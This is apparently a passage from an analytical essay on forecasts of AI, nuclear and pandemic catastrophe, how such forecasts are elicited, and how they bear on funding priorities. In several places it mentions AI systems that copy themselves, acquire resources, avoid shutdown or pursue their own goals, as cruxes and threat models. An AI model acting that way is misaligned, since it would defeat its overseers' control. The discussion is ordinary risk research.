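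The contrast between forecasters' short-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence of how far to trust them, because someone who sincerely believes that dangerous AI is decades away would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Their misjudgment of other people's views is better evidence, because they could have found out what those views were.

Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more practical explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, then waited so long for feedback that they no longer remembered their reasoning clearly. Another wondered whether working in teams had made people stubborn. In addition, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out.

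Dropout matters for the forecasts as well as the debate. A commenter argued that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project are probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Also, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which could well have raised the experts' AI forecasts. That connection explains their nuclear forecasts less well, because effective altruists have often rated extinction from nuclear war as quite unlikely. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance of such an extinction at 0.55% by 2100, more than five times Ord's estimate, even though his covers a longer period and a broader kind of disaster.

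The XPT's superforecasters also don't represent all good forecasters. When Hadshar collected the figures, the forecasting website Metaculus, which has done well in forecasting contests, gave a 3.99% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 1.9% chance of human extinction from AI. Its extinction forecast was five times that of the superforecasters.

### A longer argument between 22 people

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to rule out too little discussion as the reason for the lack of agreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote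 and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

A group concerned about AI risk and a group of skeptics forecast the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

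The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

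A forecast already includes the evidence the forecaster expects to see. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimate is 25% and who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event doesn't occur, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, and most of the time her estimate will move less than five points. The METR finding would have raised the skeptics' estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave the finding only about a 1% chance.

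Progress on many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, so the experts' better record on AI benchmarks is unlikely to win over many skeptics. Skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The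 concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

The forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. These figures cover a broader set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the skeptics' 30% is not a forecast of extinction alone. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about when AI will do severe harm.

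### The trouble with small probabilities

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about getting good forecasts from people comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Small probabilities are much harder to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The chance of that outcome was 37% by the first forecaster's estimates and 90% by the second's, so even 100 resolved questions favor the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

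The way a question is asked can change the answers by about six orders of magnitude. In a survey of the public for the XPT, the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

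Neither answer is obviously right, because percentages pull people toward whole numbers and a list that includes lightning deaths pulls them toward tiny ones. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The commenter accepted this but replied that a much smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand. The institute had tried the two formats only on the public, so its results can't rule this out.

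Some of the instability may have causes other than format. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes two identically worded surveys by Greenberg, each with over 200 online respondents, that produced medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Many people probably have no number in mind until somebody asks. This makes the reassurance about experts more plausible, since the experts had already thought about the subject.

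When the XPT survey asked the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk from AI and of total extinction risk fell by a similar factor. AI made up 40% of the total in percentages and 50% in odds. The format changed AI's share far less than it changed the level of risk, which makes the share more useful for setting priorities.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

AIRO's catastrophe forecasts come from AI models, so they aren't affected by forecasters dropping out or by team loyalties. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The test draws questions from data series, such as stock prices, and from prediction platforms, whose questions more often call for judgment about one-off events. The institute's *AI models have likely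 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, built by the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this and adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Its complaint about models copying market prices is harder to dismiss, because in an earlier test GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

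*AI forecasting in 2026* also urges caution about claims that AI matches human forecasters, particularly those based on questions about past events, because the answer can leak into what a model reads. ForecastBench avoids that problem by scoring forecasts made before the outcome. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models, the kind AIRO uses, were about six months behind.

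Forecasts of catastrophe differ from ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander reports that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them. Funders need conditional forecasts to judge whether a policy would help. AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

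Copying is again a worry for rare events, because AIRO's 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is very close to the XPT experts' published 12%. To learn more, the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the range of outcomes. A few thousand replays would also show how often a disaster with a forecast chance of one in a hundred happens, though the game is far simpler than the real world.

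## How the numbers are used to set priorities

Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not tell a foundation where to send its next dollar. A risk can be large and impossible to reduce, or small and cheap to remove. The value of an extra dollar is roughly

value = p × L × r

where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *r* is the share of the risk that the dollar removes. The XPT's headline figures are estimates of *p* alone.

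### AI spending against nuclear spending

Suppose a $100 million AI safety program would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. Using the superforecasters' medians, the probability of extinction by 2100 from this cause would fall from 0.38% to about 0.376%. Their median for nuclear extinction is 0.074%, so a nuclear program with the same budget would have to remove about 5% of that risk to do as much good. If the goal is instead to prevent any catastrophe, and all catastrophes count equally whether or not anyone survives, the superforecasters' figures favor nuclear spending. The table shows how effective nuclear spending has to be, compared with AI spending, for the two to be equally worthwhile, where effectiveness is the share of the risk that a dollar removes.

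| Whose medians for 2100 | What counts | AI | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear spending must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction only | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 times as effective |
| Experts | Extinction only | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 times as effective |
| Superforecasters | Any catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 0.53 times as effective |
| Experts | Any catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 1.5 times as effective |

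A foundation that cares only about extinction would therefore make much the same choice between AI and nuclear risk whichever group it believed. The disagreement matters more when the foundation compares either risk with a problem such as malaria, because the same programs prevent seven or eight times as much extinction risk by the experts' figures as by the other group's. For catastrophes, the two groups rank AI and nuclear risk differently. But each group's estimates for the two risks are within a factor of two of each other, and nobody knows the effectiveness of spending on either risk that precisely.

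Most funders presumably fall between these two positions, and think extinction is worse than a catastrophe with survivors but not the only thing that matters. By the superforecasters' medians, AI comes first if extinction is more than about seven times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will put the ratio well above seven, but someone who counts only deaths may put it lower. If catastrophes with survivors kill 10% of humanity on average, the medians imply about 57 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 48 million from nuclear weapons. If they kill 20%, the figures are about 75 million and 89 million, so nuclear weapons come first. By the experts' medians, AI comes first in all these cases.

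*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a personal post by someone who had analyzed the tournament's data, uses the superforecasters' median forecasts to estimate the dollar value of reducing each risk. It multiplies each probability by the number of Americans who would die, values each life at $7 million, and discounts future deaths by 3% a year. By this method, a 1% cut in the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 is worth $21 billion to the United States, and the same cut for AI is worth $8.4 billion. For extinction by 2100, the order reverses, with a 1% cut worth $10.5 billion for AI and $2 billion for nuclear risk.

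The post puts the value of a 1% cut in all catastrophic risk at $44 billion for the period to 2050 but only $25 billion for the period to 2100. These figures are inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one, and the post warns that nobody has checked its calculations. The figures match a calculation that discounts every death as if it happened in the final year of the period. Discounting each death from the year it happens would raise all the values for the period to 2100, and the nuclear ones most, because the superforecasters expected more of the nuclear risk to come early.

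Estimates of *r* are much rarer than estimates of *p*. The larger panel on nuclear war thought six policies together would halve the risk of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people. The biosecurity experts thought that stronger AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk in one scenario by about two-thirds. Calculating an effect per dollar from either figure would also require knowing what the policies cost and how much more likely a grant would make their adoption.

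### What the participants would fund

The XPT's organizers also surveyed participants before and after the tournament about how they would allocate money and staff. Hadshar quotes three questions: how participants would divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers who could work in many fields, and $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on it.

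Two groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, and AI got the largest share in eleven of the twelve answers. The exception came after the tournament, when the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. In both surveys, both groups gave AI a smaller share on the $50 billion question than on either of the other two.

The $10,000 and the 100 researchers are marginal allocations, added to what the world already spends, while the $50 billion is a total allocation that starts from zero. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI risk deserved less money overall than nuclear risk but was further from receiving the amount it deserved.

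Both views can be right in a simple model. Suppose that doubling a field's existing budget halves the risk removed by the next dollar, that AI and nuclear risk are equally easy to reduce, and that all catastrophes are equally bad. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' median forecasts and divided $50 billion between the two from scratch would give about $33 billion to nuclear risk and $17 billion to AI. But if the world were already spending $1 billion a year on nuclear risk and $100 million on AI safety, the next dollar would do about five times as much good in AI safety. The same person should then give the whole $10,000 to AI, because such a small sum barely changes the effect of the next dollar.

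The wording of the two questions may also have contributed to the difference in answers. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, where the superforecasters ranked AI first, and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, where they ranked nuclear weapons first. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had put AI first on the $50 billion question before the tournament. They may have changed their minds during it, or the people who dropped out may have favored AI.

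These answers also reflect spending in 2022. The best use of the next dollar can change even if every probability stays the same, because extra money does less good in a field that has already attracted a lot of new funding. Hadshar notes that for someone choosing a career, personal fit may matter more than any of these forecasts.

### Is faster science worth the risk?

The most elaborate use of the XPT's figures concerns biology. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science in general. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it could also bring forward the day when small groups can engineer new pandemics. Clancy calls the period after that day the "time of perils".

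He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. The parent can delay it by a year, but only by pausing science for a year. Without the pause, the child spends one more year exposed to an added chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are lost, each worth *U*. The benefits of the year of science arrive late, and only the grandchild enjoys them. They raise the value of the grandchild's life by a proportion *x* through higher income and *y* through better health. Science is worth continuing if

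2dU < (x + y)U

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which makes a life 0.125% better on his scale of well-being. He credits science with 56% of the recent growth in life expectancy, which adds another 0.261%. Half the sum is about 0.2%, so the parent should prefer the pause only if *d* is higher. His full model adds up the well-being of everyone alive now or in the future. It gives less weight to distant years, because he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. In his preferred version, the break-even point is 0.12% a year.

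Clancy derives *d* from the XPT in several steps. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the biorisk experts gave 10.25%. He raises these forecasts because some forecasters may have given low figures only because they expected advanced AI or some other disaster to transform the world first. He then looks for a starting date and a jump in annual risk that fit the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and settles on a starting date of about 2037 or 2038. Finally, he estimates deaths by assuming that pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction kill 20%.

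The added risk of death works out to 0.0021% a year from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the experts'. Clancy compares the first to an extra pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 in 2021 every 48 years, and the second to one every two and a half years. The experts' figure is 18 times the superforecasters' but still less than a third of the break-even point, so under both groups' forecasts the benefits of faster science outweigh the added risk, as long as extinction is left out.

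Including extinction changes this. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk are 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' figures should not want faster science if they think humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present well-being. By proportion, someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future at more than 14,000 years to conclude the same. Whether to fund faster science therefore depends on *L*, the value of the future, and on which group's forecasts to believe.

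Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' lower figure. One reason to be wary of the experts' higher figure is that their sample is small. Their median of 1%, which could tip the model's result against faster science, is a single biorisk expert's answer.

He treats the XPT's figures as the best available and says critics should have to justify any others. That seems reasonable for the question about pathogens that kill 1% of humanity, because the teams debated it for months, but it is harder to defend for extinction, which they never discussed.

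### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The XPT's figures reached a much larger audience in October 2026, when the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published its report. The World Health Summit advertised the report in *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* as a new framework for prioritizing action. The medical journal's commission began in 2022. IHME (2022), the health-statistics institute whose director co-chairs it, announced then that the commission would examine pandemics, climate change, conflict, aging populations, obesity, drug-resistant infections and other threats that emerged.

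*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the final list has 17 threats. The Commission measures them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. To qualify, a threat had to cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100 in the Commission's reference scenario, about twice as many as COVID-19 caused. The Commission also estimates how much of each loss is "amenable", or still preventable through policy, by taking the gap between the best and worst plausible futures in its models. Obesity has 23 billion amenable DALYs.

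Amenable DALYs combine the probability and size of a loss with the share of it that policy could prevent. They are a better guide to priorities than probability alone, but they leave out cost, so they can't show where a dollar would do the most good.

The Commission had no historical record from which to model human extinction, so it used forecasts. According to Anderson, the Commission reports that superforecasters gave a 0.4% probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and AI specialists gave 3%. Both figures are from the XPT, with the first rounded from 0.38%.

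The forecasts can be roughly converted into DALYs. If about 10 billion people are alive and each would lose 40 healthy years, a 0.4% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 1.6 billion DALYs, just enough to get onto the list. The experts' forecast of 3% gives 12 billion. Even if policy could remove all of that risk, it would save only about half as many DALYs as policy could save on obesity. But DALYs count only the health of people who exist, not people who would never be born, so someone who values future generations could accept these figures and still rank AI far above obesity.

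The XPT's question also doesn't match the threat on the Commission's list, which is the malicious use of AI, for example to build biological weapons. XPT forecasters estimated the risk of extinction caused by AI in general, and many of their teams' arguments concerned systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. The 0.4% and 3% therefore include risks outside the listed threat. The forecasters also weren't asked how far policy could lower the risk, and the Commission would need that estimate to produce an amenable figure.

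The forecasts are also four years old, and both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The figures still support the modest claim that well-informed people who had spent months on the question did not think the risk of extinction from AI was negligible. They are poor evidence of how likely extinction from AI looks in 2026, and of where AI belongs in a ranking of 17 threats. Newer surveys could update the forecasts of catastrophe, but the 2026 results from LEAP and AIRO use the 10% threshold, so they can't directly replace a forecast of extinction.

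### Should anyone use such numbers?

Some people think the exercise is a mistake. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) uses as his example a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10%. People in the field call such a figure P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Setting a deadline and waiting to see whether the forecast comes true does not help if the event is the death of everyone.

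Harford also doubts that most such numbers are meant to inform decisions. He says people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. He worries that attention to AI distracts from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He is less critical of AIRO, because its models also forecast smaller disasters, which we can observe and which might help us understand larger ones.

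His best argument applies even to accurate forecasts. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if the forecast had been exactly right, the company could not have learned from it that much of that power would go into laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could not learn from a correct 2% forecast of AI catastrophe whether to worry about terrorists with chatbots or about AI systems that resist being shut down, which call for different policies.

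Karger had replied to the general objection two years earlier, when he complained to Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that policy discussions already rest on unstated forecasts. People who refuse to give a number still rely on a forecast when they make a decision. For example, a foundation that gives all its money to AI safety, while believing that nuclear programs are just as effective per dollar, is acting as if AI catastrophes are more likely or much worse. If the foundation writes down its probability, other people can dispute it.

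Karger's point is a good reason to state forecasts, but not a reason to trust them. A figure such as 0.38% looks more precise than the evidence behind it, and readers may give it more weight than they would give to "unlikely". That danger is greatest when a number is quoted without its definition and date, as P(doom) often is. The XPT avoided much of this by specifying both and by asking the same superforecasters about several risks. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, so the results don't draw attention only to AI.

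The problem in Van der Heijden's story is harder to solve with a better probability, because the planners needed to know what kind of future their number described. The closest equivalents to that information here are the teams' written scenarios and the forecasts of what particular policies would achieve. A government could act on an estimate that six nuclear policies would halve the risk, even if it was unsure whether the risk was 1% or 5%.
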